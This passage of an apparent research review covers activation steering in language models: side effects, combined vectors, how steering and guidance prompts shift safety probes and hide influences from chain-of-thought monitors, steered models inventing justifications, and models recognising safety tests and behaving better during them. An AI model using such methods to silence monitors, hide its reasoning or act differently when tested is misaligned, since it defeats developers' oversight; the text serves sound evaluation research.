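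### Forecasting side effects without steering

The example also suggests that a better forecast would estimate how the steering vector changes as it passes through the model, then compare the result with what each behaviour responds to. Ong and colleagues did this using only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model.

They first trained a linear probe for each behaviour, four or five layers after the layer where steering takes place. They then fitted a matrix, the propagation map, that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

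wⱼ · (Pvᵢ)

where vᵢ is the steering vector, P is the propagation map and wⱼ holds the probe's weights. The map carries the vector forward to the later layer, and the probe scores what arrives. Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the forecast can have opposite signs in the two directions.

The map correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models, counting only the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. But cosine similarity, applied to its own top tenth, was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases, and these differences from the map are too small to distinguish from chance. The map has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a newly steered behaviour. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared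 with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The map also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because it needs only a probe for them.

Neither method comes close to the correlation of 0.83 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements would allow. The propagation map seems to cause little of that gap. When the researchers steered the model and applied the same probes to the real change in activations, the rankings improved clearly on only one of the three models. Probes trained on ordinary text apparently have trouble with steered activations, so they may be unreliable as monitors when a model is being steered.

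The size of a side effect depends more on the behaviour being measured than on the one being steered. Some behaviours, such as initiative, change under almost any steering. A developer with past measurements can therefore find the largest side effects more reliably by listing these sensitive behaviours than by using the forecast. The forecast is more useful for choosing what to test first. At one setting, it nearly always predicted the right sign for the large effects it flagged, but it flagged only about a fifth of all large effects.

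### Side effects on safety tests

A judge's scores for style and helpfulness may provide little information about safety, so fixed safety tests are a useful second source of evidence. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets that also covered reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

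An entanglement score measures the side effects of steering as the square root of the average squared change on datasets outside the steered category. If results on four of these datasets change by 0, 0, 0 and 10 percentage points, the score is 5. Squaring gives large changes more weight but removes the sign, so an improvement of 10 points counts the same as a loss of 10.

Social behaviours and moral or political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Steering models to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic. This steering severely affected moral judgement and open bias in Llama-3.1-8B, but had a negligible effect on them in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

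Side effects depended heavily on the steering method. For harmful requests, the two methods that project out a direction produced at least 4.5 units of intended change per unit of entanglement wherever Siu and colleagues report a figure, while the three that add a vector never reached 1. But a method that adds vectors had the best ratio for reducing bias on two of the three models, so projecting out is not safer in general. Steering only when the input meets a condition is meant to limit side effects, but it did not always help. When the researchers used it against hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the model became partly jailbroken and much more openly biased.

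The finding that reasoning barely changes does not hold for every kind of steering. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that changes several sparse autoencoder features at once to match a written request such as "be funny". Steering lowered accuracy on 171 exam questions from 64% to 46% for Llama-8B and from 86% to 73% for Llama-70B. Putting the same request in the prompt caused no loss. Some of the steered responses were incoherent, and the researchers counted a response as wrong if it gave no clear answer. Siu and colleagues screened their steering vectors by how much each one altered the model's predictions on harmless prompts, which may explain why reasoning held up better in their tests.

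### Effects that spread but still add up

If every vector has side effects, a developer who uses two together needs to know whether testing each one alone is enough. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that steering one feature often affects many concepts, but reported a "near absence of interaction effects" between features.

They generated sentences from a grammar, which let them label each one exactly for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In tests of what the features responded to, most tracked only one concept. To steer a concept, they found the feature with the most influence on it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes at the last layer measured how the model's representation of every concept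 changed.

The features were much less specific to their own concepts when steered. Mueller and colleagues divided each feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the others. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings. With eight other values, a ratio of 0.3 means that the average side effect is about 40% as large as the intended effect.

The researchers then steered two features together and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum explained 93% to 100% of the variation in the joint effect. So two tools can each have side effects without interacting. For example, suppose one vector raises a model's score for positive sentiment by 2 and for scientific content by 1, while another raises scientific content by 2 and lowers positive sentiment by 0.5. If they don't interact, using both raises positive sentiment by 1.5 and scientific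 content by 3, the sums of their separate effects.

If the side effects of steering vectors add together, ten vectors would need only ten separate tests, rather than 45 to cover every pair. But small side effects in the same direction could also add up to a large one, even if each vector passed its own test.

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Mueller and colleagues measured log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are 0 and two vectors each add 2. Each vector alone raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 88%, and together they raise it to 98%. The combined gain is 48 percentage points, although the separate gains add up to 76. An engineer who measured how often the model refuses would therefore see a large interaction that doesn't appear in the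 log-odds.

The experiment tested four concepts in two small models, using short artificial sentences, and measured probe readings instead of generated text. Small differences have more chances to grow in longer answers.

### Activations outside their natural range

Adding up effects assumes that the model processes a steered activation much as it would an ordinary one. But training teaches a model to handle only the activations its own layers produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of changing activations, including adding a difference of means and replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three produced activations that differed measurably from the model's natural ones.

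The researchers built a tiny network to show why this could matter. It takes an activation of four numbers and passes it to three units, each of which outputs 0 if its result is negative:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

The network classifies an input as A if the outputs add up to more than 0, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The steering vector is the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and should change the classification from B to A.

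| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works in both cases, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which never responds to a natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who saw only the final classification would wrongly conclude that the vector had used the network's normal way of recognising A.

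A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. The researchers added a third class, C, and a number representing the context. The network still classifies the steered activation as A when that number is below 0.75, but as C when it is above 0.75. Without steering, no value below 1 would make the network switch to C. Tests in contexts where the effect doesn't appear would miss the problem, and nobody can test every context.

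Moving an activation outside its natural range can also be harmless. In the same network, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation may produce one far from that range. The added terms cancel in each of the three units' sums, so their outputs and the classification stay the same. Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a change is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. A change that has no effect in one layer may still have an effect in a later one.

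Some researchers measure how far an intervention shifts a model's activations, to check whether the shift itself could explain their results. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B in four ways while it rated its confidence in an answer. Changes at the token just after the answer altered the rating, but the same changes one token later had almost no effect. The activations moved by similar amounts at both positions, and by no more than natural activations differ from one another. General disruption is a poor explanation because it would have altered the rating in both cases.

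The comparison with a nearby token is stronger evidence than the size of the shift. In the tiny network, the steering vector has a length of about 0.87, while the two closest natural activations are 1 apart. A check based only on distance would therefore have accepted the vector, even though it opened the hidden pathway.

Changing the path that steering takes through the model's activations may also help. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week, which lie in order around a loop in its activations. Steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle of the loop, where natural activations are rare. The model's predictions then jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely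 than any day. When they steered along the loop instead, the predictions passed through the days in order. This method requires knowing the shape in advance, which is harder for a concept like honesty than for weekdays.

### Steering with several vectors

Results are less clear-cut in studies of generated text than in probe readings. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied up to four writing-style vectors at once to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tried adding the vectors after removing any overlap between them, applying each at a different layer, and averaging them in two ways. With every method, the styles became much weaker as the number of vectors grew, and stronger steering made the text less coherent.

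Some of that weakening occurs because the average of four vectors contains only a quarter of each, so each style would fade even if the effects added perfectly, unless the developer raised the strength to compensate. Averaging does not explain the losses when the researchers added the vectors or used separate layers. The results for vectors without overlap also show that placing vectors at right angles is not enough to prevent weakening.

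Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success combining steering vectors. They steered four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters towards another language, compliance with harmful requests, or brevity. They first found a layer and strength that worked well for each vector alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. On all four models, combining language with harmful compliance worked better on average than asking for both in the prompt. Combining language with brevity usually worked less well than prompting.

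Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles, as the language and compliance vectors are. The language and brevity vectors overlap slightly at late layers. The evidence is thin because the researchers tested only two pairs and one exploratory combination of all three vectors, and the overlap appears mostly after the layers where they steered. They also compared the combinations with prompting, which shows whether a combination is useful but not whether one vector weakened the other.

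To measure that, a researcher needs results with neither tool, with each alone and with both. The interaction is then

I = y₁₂ − y₁ − y₂ + y₀

where y₀ is the score with neither tool, y₁ and y₂ are the scores with one each, and y₁₂ is the score with both. Sprejer and colleagues ran all four conditions with a prompt and Auto Steer, so their averages are enough to work it out. The style score in the table measures how well an answer matched the requested style, on a scale up to 5.

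| | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style score, Llama-8B | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 | +0.32 |
| Style score, Llama-70B | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 | −0.26 |
| Accuracy, Llama-8B | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% | +4.5 points |
| Accuracy, Llama-70B | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% | +4.2 points |

The prompt and the steering strengthened each other's effect on style in the smaller model and weakened it in the larger one. In both models, adding the prompt recovered some of the accuracy lost to steering. Sprejer and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the effects add. The differences in judged style are small and could partly reflect noise.

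When tools interact, it is also unclear how much of the result to credit to each one. In Llama-8B, steering raises the style score by 0.56 if the developer adds it first, but by 0.88 if the prompt is already there, and both figures are correct. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Steerability 360* that when steering methods are combined, each method's contribution "is not well understood, largely due to non-linear interactions". Their open-source toolkit lets researchers combine changes to the prompt, weights, activations and word selection, and compare the results on the same task.

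In one test, Miehling and colleagues combined two methods for steering Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used PASTA to make the model pay more attention to an instruction to be truthful, and DeAL to search among possible continuations for a good one. Together, the two methods could give a better balance between truthful and informative answers than either alone. The researchers suspect that PASTA gives DeAL better candidates to choose from. The final scores can't test that explanation directly, but comparing DeAL's candidates with and without PASTA would.

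## How steering and instructions alter what other monitors report

Steering shifts the scores of probes that read the steered activations, even when it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Instructions in the prompt can change the reasons a model gives for its actions without changing the actions, which misleads monitors that read its reasoning.

### A shifted score and a fixed threshold

Steering shifts a probe's score at the steered layer by the same amount, α(w·v), for every input, but the effect on the monitor's errors depends on its threshold.

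Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones. The threshold for flagging a case is 2, and 100 cases in a million are harmful.

| Shift from steering | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Harmful cases caught | False alarms per million cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 2.3% | 84 | 22,700 | 0.98 |
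| +1 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 98 | 158,600 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 50.0% | 0.13% | 50 | 1,350 | 0.98 |

A shift of +1 gives the reviewers seven times as many false alarms. A shift of −1 makes the monitor miss half of the harmful cases, though it may look like an improvement because the alarms nearly stop. The AUROC stays the same because every score moves by the same amount. A developer who knows the shift can move the threshold to match, but then needs separate thresholds for steered and unsteered traffic.

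The AUROC does change if the steering applies only to some inputs. If a system steers only the harmful cases and the steering lowers their scores by 1, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92.

Shifts in practice can be much larger than 1. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B, using each direction both as a detector and as a steering vector. They scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. In the example above, steering at that strength along the probe's own direction would be a shift of 3, and 84.1% of harmless cases would set off the alarm. At a strength of −1, the probe would catch only 2.3% of harmful cases. Bajwa and Poesio tried strengths from −2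 to 2.

Some methods even choose the steering strength to produce a particular reading. The probes in *RAPTOR* (2026) convert a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the method calculates the strength that brings this probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001. A probability of 0.9999 requires a score of about 9.21, so the strength is

α = (9.21 − s)/(w·v)

The probe will then report 0.9999 at that layer whatever the model goes on to do.

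The size of the shift also depends on how the developer built the two directions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for evaluation awareness in ten open models, using 36 pairs of prompt wordings. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same wording but different test items. If w and v both have length 1 and α is 3, the score shifts by 3 when the directions match and by about 1.1 when their similarity is 0.37. The developer therefore has to calculate w·v to predict the shift, even if the probe and the steering vector both represent "evaluation awareness."

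Model updates can also cause such shifts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how false-positive rates change when developers update a model but keep the old probe and threshold.

### Why later layers need a different correction

Developers may have good reason to steer at one layer and read at another, since Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. When they do, the formula α(w·v) no longer gives the shift, because the steered activation also changes what the layers in between compute.

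*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows a steered activation from layer to layer. Subtracting the unsteered activation gives the shift at a later layer k:

δₖ = αv + Σ[Fⱼ(h′ⱼ) − Fⱼ(hⱼ)]

Here Fⱼ is what layer j adds to the residual stream, and h′ⱼ and hⱼ are the layer's inputs with and without steering. The sum covers the layers between the steering and the probe. The probe's score changes by wₖ·δₖ, which can be larger or smaller than α(wₖ·v) or have the opposite sign. This change also varies with the input, so steering can change a later probe's AUROC as well as its error rates.

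A shift may shrink because layers often partly cancel what earlier layers add. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to oppose the previous layer's, with cosine similarities typically between −0.15 and −0.3. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

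The next layer corrects only some parts of the change that steering makes. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer's response to small changes with a matrix, the Jacobian, and looked at the directions that the previous layer used most. The next layer tended either to cancel a change in one of these directions completely or to increase it by about half. Suppose steering adds (1, 1) to a two-number activation. If the next layer cancels changes in the first number and increases changes in the second by half, the shift becomes (0, 1.5). A probe that reads the first number reports a shift of 1 at the steered layer and 0 at the next, while a probe that reads the second reports 1 and then 1.5.

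Other measurements show shifts growing overall through later layers. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between steered and unsteered activations increased from about 12° at the steered layer to over 40° at the last. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to an activation's direction and length that started at the same size. By the final layer, the changes to direction had grown 24.8-fold and the changes to length 7.8-fold. This growth is compatible with the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found, because a shift can grow overall while shrinking along the direction that a particular probe reads.

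A single correction for every input should work best at layers close to the steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that the shifts caused by steering had cosine similarities of at least 0.8 at the next layer. The similarity declined at later layers but never fell below 0.3.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved under standard assumptions that almost certainly no prompt can put a model into exactly the same state as steering does. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so they can reach only isolated points in the space of activations, and steering almost never lands exactly on one. The researchers also searched for matching prompts on three models and found none. The proof doesn't show that probes fail on steered activations, since an activation very close to a natural one would get nearly the same score. But it is a reason to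 calibrate probes on steered runs rather than on prompts meant to reproduce the steered state.

Steering leaves traces that a probe can detect. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes linear probes trained to tell steered activations in Llama-3.1-8B from unsteered ones. The probes did this very well, even with the length of the activations held constant, but were less accurate near the last few layers.

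### Detecting, steering and silencing

A developer who has found a direction for some behaviour may use it both to detect the behaviour and to suppress it. Suppose the developer projects out v, and the probe uses the same direction, so that w = v. Then the probe's score is

s′ = v·h′ + b = b

for every input. With b = 0, it reads zero whether or not the behaviour stops. Its AUROC is 0.5, and with a threshold of 2 it never raises an alarm.

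Steering along a probe's own direction can also change its score without fixing the behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested this with hallucination probes in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. Steering at six strengths per model corrected no hallucinated answers. The scores at the steered layer would still have changed with the steering strength, according to the formula. The probes may have detected something that accompanies hallucination but doesn't cause it, or the steering may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer and one token position.

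In April 2026 an independent researcher compared using a direction in a model's activations to detect a behaviour, to steer it, and to "silence" it by projecting the direction out. Steering shows whether a direction can change the behaviour, while silencing tests whether the model needs that direction to produce it. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy in four model families, with directions found by difference of means and by logistic regression. Every direction could steer its behaviour, but removing the direction often didn't reduce the behaviour.

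| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced the behaviour | Reduced the behaviour |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Increased it by 3 percentage points | Reduced the behaviour |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced the behaviour | Had no clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed to reduce it | Failed in three of four saved versions of the model |

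According to the researcher, this happens because a difference of means can mix the cause of a behaviour with something that merely accompanies it. Suppose the first number in an activation drives refusal and the second tracks how formal the request is. If the requests that the model refused in the training data were also more formal, the difference of means might be (3, 4), which gives v = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. For an informal request with the activation (3, 0), projecting out v leaves (1.92, −1.44). The probe then reads zero, but 64% of the refusal signal remains, so the model may still refuse.

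One remedy is to find the direction along which examples of the same class vary most, remove it, then recalculate the difference of means. On Gemma-2, projecting out the corrected direction reduced refusal by 17 percentage points. On Llama-3, the correction gave slightly worse results for refusal, so the researcher proposed using it only when the original and corrected directions have a cosine similarity below 0.8. With this rule, the researcher found a direction that suppressed the behaviour in 17 of 22 cases and correctly identified the other five as cases where none would work. But the researcher chose the cutoff using the same 22 cases, so the rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

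The researcher reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, which contradicts the 0.49 given for the difference of means on Mistral-7B. On that model, the direction may have failed to suppress refusal because it didn't detect it. The Gemma-2 result is better evidence that a direction can detect and steer a behaviour without being necessary for it.

### Self-repair

Removing a direction can also fail because later layers compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed individual layers from Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, while it recalled facts. Later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output. A behaviour may therefore have depended on a direction even if it survives that direction's removal.

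*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later parts of the model constantly counteract the signal, and that they stop when ablation removes it. On this account, later parts do not switch on to repair the damage.

They tested this mainly in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of the signal from these neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict. For most of them, the contribution E followed a straight line:

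E = c + γλ

Here c is the component's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is its response to the signal. A component with a negative γ opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

Suppose the main neurons add 10 to the correct verdict, and a counterweight has c = 1 and γ = −3. Normally the counterweight contributes −2, so the total is 8. Without the signal, the main neurons contribute nothing and the counterweight contributes 1, so the total is 1. Removing a contribution of 10 therefore lowers the total by only 7. The difference of 3 looks like a repair, but the counterweight followed the same rule in both cases.

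Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at other strengths well. On a different task, the researchers tested ten attention heads (units within an attention block) in GPT-2 Small, an older model. Seven followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. These results support the idea of a constant response. But the researchers chose the 81 components because they were visibly linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

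A probe's position affects whether it can detect self-repair. A probe at the layer where the developer removes a direction can't detect recovery in later layers. A probe at a later layer might detect it, if the layers in between rebuild the signal the probe reads. But the model can also recover part of its output without restoring the original direction, so even a later probe may miss the recovery.

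### Direct tests of probes on steered models

Very few experiments test whether a probe stays accurate while a model is being steered. Ong and colleagues came close to this test by applying their probes to steered activations to predict side effects, but the predictions clearly improved on only one of three models.

Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Subliminal Clocks*. They studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model that starts with a row of blanks and gradually fills them in. Probes at each layer estimated what share of the text the model had completed. The researchers then steered layer 6 towards a different stage of completion. The probes' estimates changed at first but had returned almost to normal by the last layers, except when the steering target was extreme. Steering at early layers affected the model's predictions little more than random changes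 did.

A developer who read only the early probes could therefore have wrongly concluded that the steering had worked. But the blanks were still in the input, so LLaDA could recompute its real progress at later layers. A model may not be able to correct a steered representation of honesty or harm as easily.

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, used a probe to control steering in an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an endless sea story, and the probe scored each passage from calm to stormy. At each step, the system generated several continuations with different steering and kept the one that scored closest to the target.

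The artist then rated 152 generated passages without knowing where they came from. His ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the probe's scores, so the probe was still useful on text from a steered model. But this correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal a constant shift, and some of the passages came from unsteered runs.

The probe sometimes scored a passage as calm when the story had drifted away from Conrad's plot, a mistake that matters for monitoring. Wei and colleagues added a second probe that rejected passages that drifted or had other faults. In long runs with a large context window, it reduced the number of faulty passages by a factor of two to three. It also rejected some passages that the first probe would have chosen, and the correlation between the first probe's scores and the target fell from 0.96 to 0.79. The second probe changed which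 text the model continued from, without directly affecting the activations.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a similar combination for a safety system. After the model reads a prompt, the system uses one probe to decide whether to steer it. A second probe reads the first few tokens of the answer and can stop the model. If steering is still active at that point, it may shift the second probe's scores, so a developer would need to measure that probe's error rates with and without steering.

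None of the experiments with LLaDA, the installation or Ong and colleagues' probes measured a safety probe's true- and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold with and without steering. The threshold example shows how large the problem could be, but not how often it occurs.

### Judges that misread steered text

Steering can also mislead behavioural monitors by producing text they were not designed to judge. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a defence called CAST, which steers a model towards refusal when it detects a harmful request. The steering made the model produce repetitive text that neither refused nor gave useful help. A model judge counted this text as compliance, so the measured attack success rate was 100%, compared with 81.5% to 98% without the defence. A developer relying on the judge would have wrongly concluded that the defence made the model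 more willing to help attackers.

### Guidance prompts and chain-of-thought monitors

Another weakness of chain-of-thought monitors is that they depend on the model writing down what influenced it. Developers can make the model less likely to do so with an ordinary instruction to ignore irrelevant details. Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested this on seven reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*.

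The researchers recorded a model's answer to a task, then added an irrelevant detail and checked whether the answer changed. In a flight-booking task, for example, the user might mention in passing that an airline had been reliable. In a second version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the answer. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the answer had changed.

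| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Same, with a guidance prompt | Direct instruction to use and hide the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | 5% | 62% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% | 25% | 68% |
| Choosing software libraries for code | 93% | 57% | 94% |

The guidance prompts were the kind a developer might use to reduce bias. For everyday choices, the prompt told the model to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. The model changed its answer almost as often as before, but mentioned the irrelevant detail much less. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had listed United's reliability as an advantage. With the prompt, it still chose United but wrote only about flight times.

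This could easily mislead a developer. If an irrelevant detail changes 40 of every 100 answers, the monitor flags about six of those 40 without the guidance prompt and two with it. Alarms fall by about two-thirds, although the bias has hardly changed.

The same prompts barely changed detection when the user told the model directly to use the detail. In 100 matched cases per task, detection went from 59% to 60% for everyday choices and from 94% to 95% for coding. A developer who tested the monitor only with direct instructions would therefore conclude that the guidance prompts were safe to use.

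The monitor may do better when the model must write down its reasoning to use the detail. Duzan and Stickland replaced some details with chains of facts that the model had to connect, such as a link between an airline and a contractor that had withheld overtime pay. For everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%. The monitor still missed about half of the changed answers, even though the researchers had told it which detail to look for.

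The effect of guidance also varied between models. On the coding task, one prompt reduced detection from 74% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 100% to 97% for GLM-4.7. For the Claude models, the monitor received a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so summarization may account for some of the missing evidence. The main monitor was fairly accurate on the text it received, agreeing with human reviewers in 88% of 120 cases.

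### Steering and written reasoning

Steering can change a model's decision directly, and the model may then justify the new decision in writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered two reasoning models towards or away from using a software tool. At the highest strengths, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the steering direction. Steering with a control vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

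In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it treated the volume control as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards tool use changed 62 of 100 decisions. Two model judges compared the steered and unsteered reasoning and agreed on how to classify 58 of the 62 changes. In 53 of those 58, they judged that the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support its new decision.

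A chain-of-thought monitor might flag these arguments as weak, but the text wouldn't show that steering had caused the decision. The judges also had an advantage over a normal monitor because they could compare each answer with the unsteered version.

Duzan and Stickland tested whether steering affects a chain-of-thought monitor. They used Qwen3-8B on the coding task and built six vectors for traits that might make its reasoning less open, such as diplomacy and concealment. They did 44 test runs with each vector. Whenever the model changed its choice of library, a GPT-4o judge checked its reasoning for the irrelevant detail.

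Without steering, the judge detected the influence in 18 of 20 changed decisions. With a vector for rationalising decisions in technical terms, it detected 12 of 19, the largest drop among the six vectors tested. If steering had no effect on detection, a difference at least this large would occur about 6.5% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.065). Testing six vectors made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance, so this is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single test.

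They then combined the vector with guidance prompts. The table gives the results for two of them, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Added prompt | Detected without steering | Detected with steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Acknowledge the detail briefly, then dismiss it | 28 of 32 (88%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Treat the detail as background noise | 22 of 23 (96%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

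A third prompt, tested only with steering, gave 94%. Adding any of the three prompts brought detection back to between 92% and 100%. The interaction is about +31 percentage points for each of the two prompts in the table, so the effect of steering alone would have poorly predicted the combined result. But both calculations use the same low figure, 12 of 19, and if that was partly due to chance, the true interaction is smaller.

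The drop also did not appear for everyday choices, where the judge detected the influence in 34% of changed decisions without steering and 38% with the same vector. On multiple-choice questions, detection was only 5% without steering, so it could hardly fall further.

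## Steering a model so that it does not act as if tested

A developer who runs a safety test usually wants to know how the model will behave in ordinary use. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, the result is too favourable. One remedy is to steer the model away from the idea of a test while the test runs. Steering then corrects the result of another tool, but only if it changes what the model recognises without directly changing the behaviour being tested.

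### How recognising a test can spoil it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes automated audits, in which one language model sets up a scenario, plays the other characters and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version and found that it brought up evaluation without prompting 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the Institute asked the models whether a setting was a test, Sonnet 4.5 performed much like the older ones, so the older models may have recognised just as many tests and mentioned it less often.

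Apollo Research, a nonprofit that also tested the model, found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being evaluated. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

Other companies' models also recognise tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports an experiment in which Neo Research measured how often models recognised a test scenario and adjusted their responses. The rate was 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it also recognised that the scenario was fictional, and the researchers attributed its low score to weaker reasoning.

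A test can completely miss a model's tendency to misbehave if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of ordinary use, recognises 80% of test prompts and never misbehaves when it recognises one. It will misbehave on 1.6% of test prompts, so a test with 100 prompts has about a one in five chance of finding no misbehaviour.

### Building and subtracting the vector

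To build the steering vector, researchers write a contrastive pair, two texts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test. In one of Anthropic's pairs, one sentence describes the assistant as an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other describes it as an AI talking with a user. The vector is the difference between the model's activations on the two texts, and the researchers steer against it at every token during the safety test.

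Researchers then measure stated awareness and misaligned behaviour. Stated awareness is the share of responses in which the model writes that it may be in a test. Misaligned behaviour is the share in which the model does what the test is meant to catch, such as deleting evidence.

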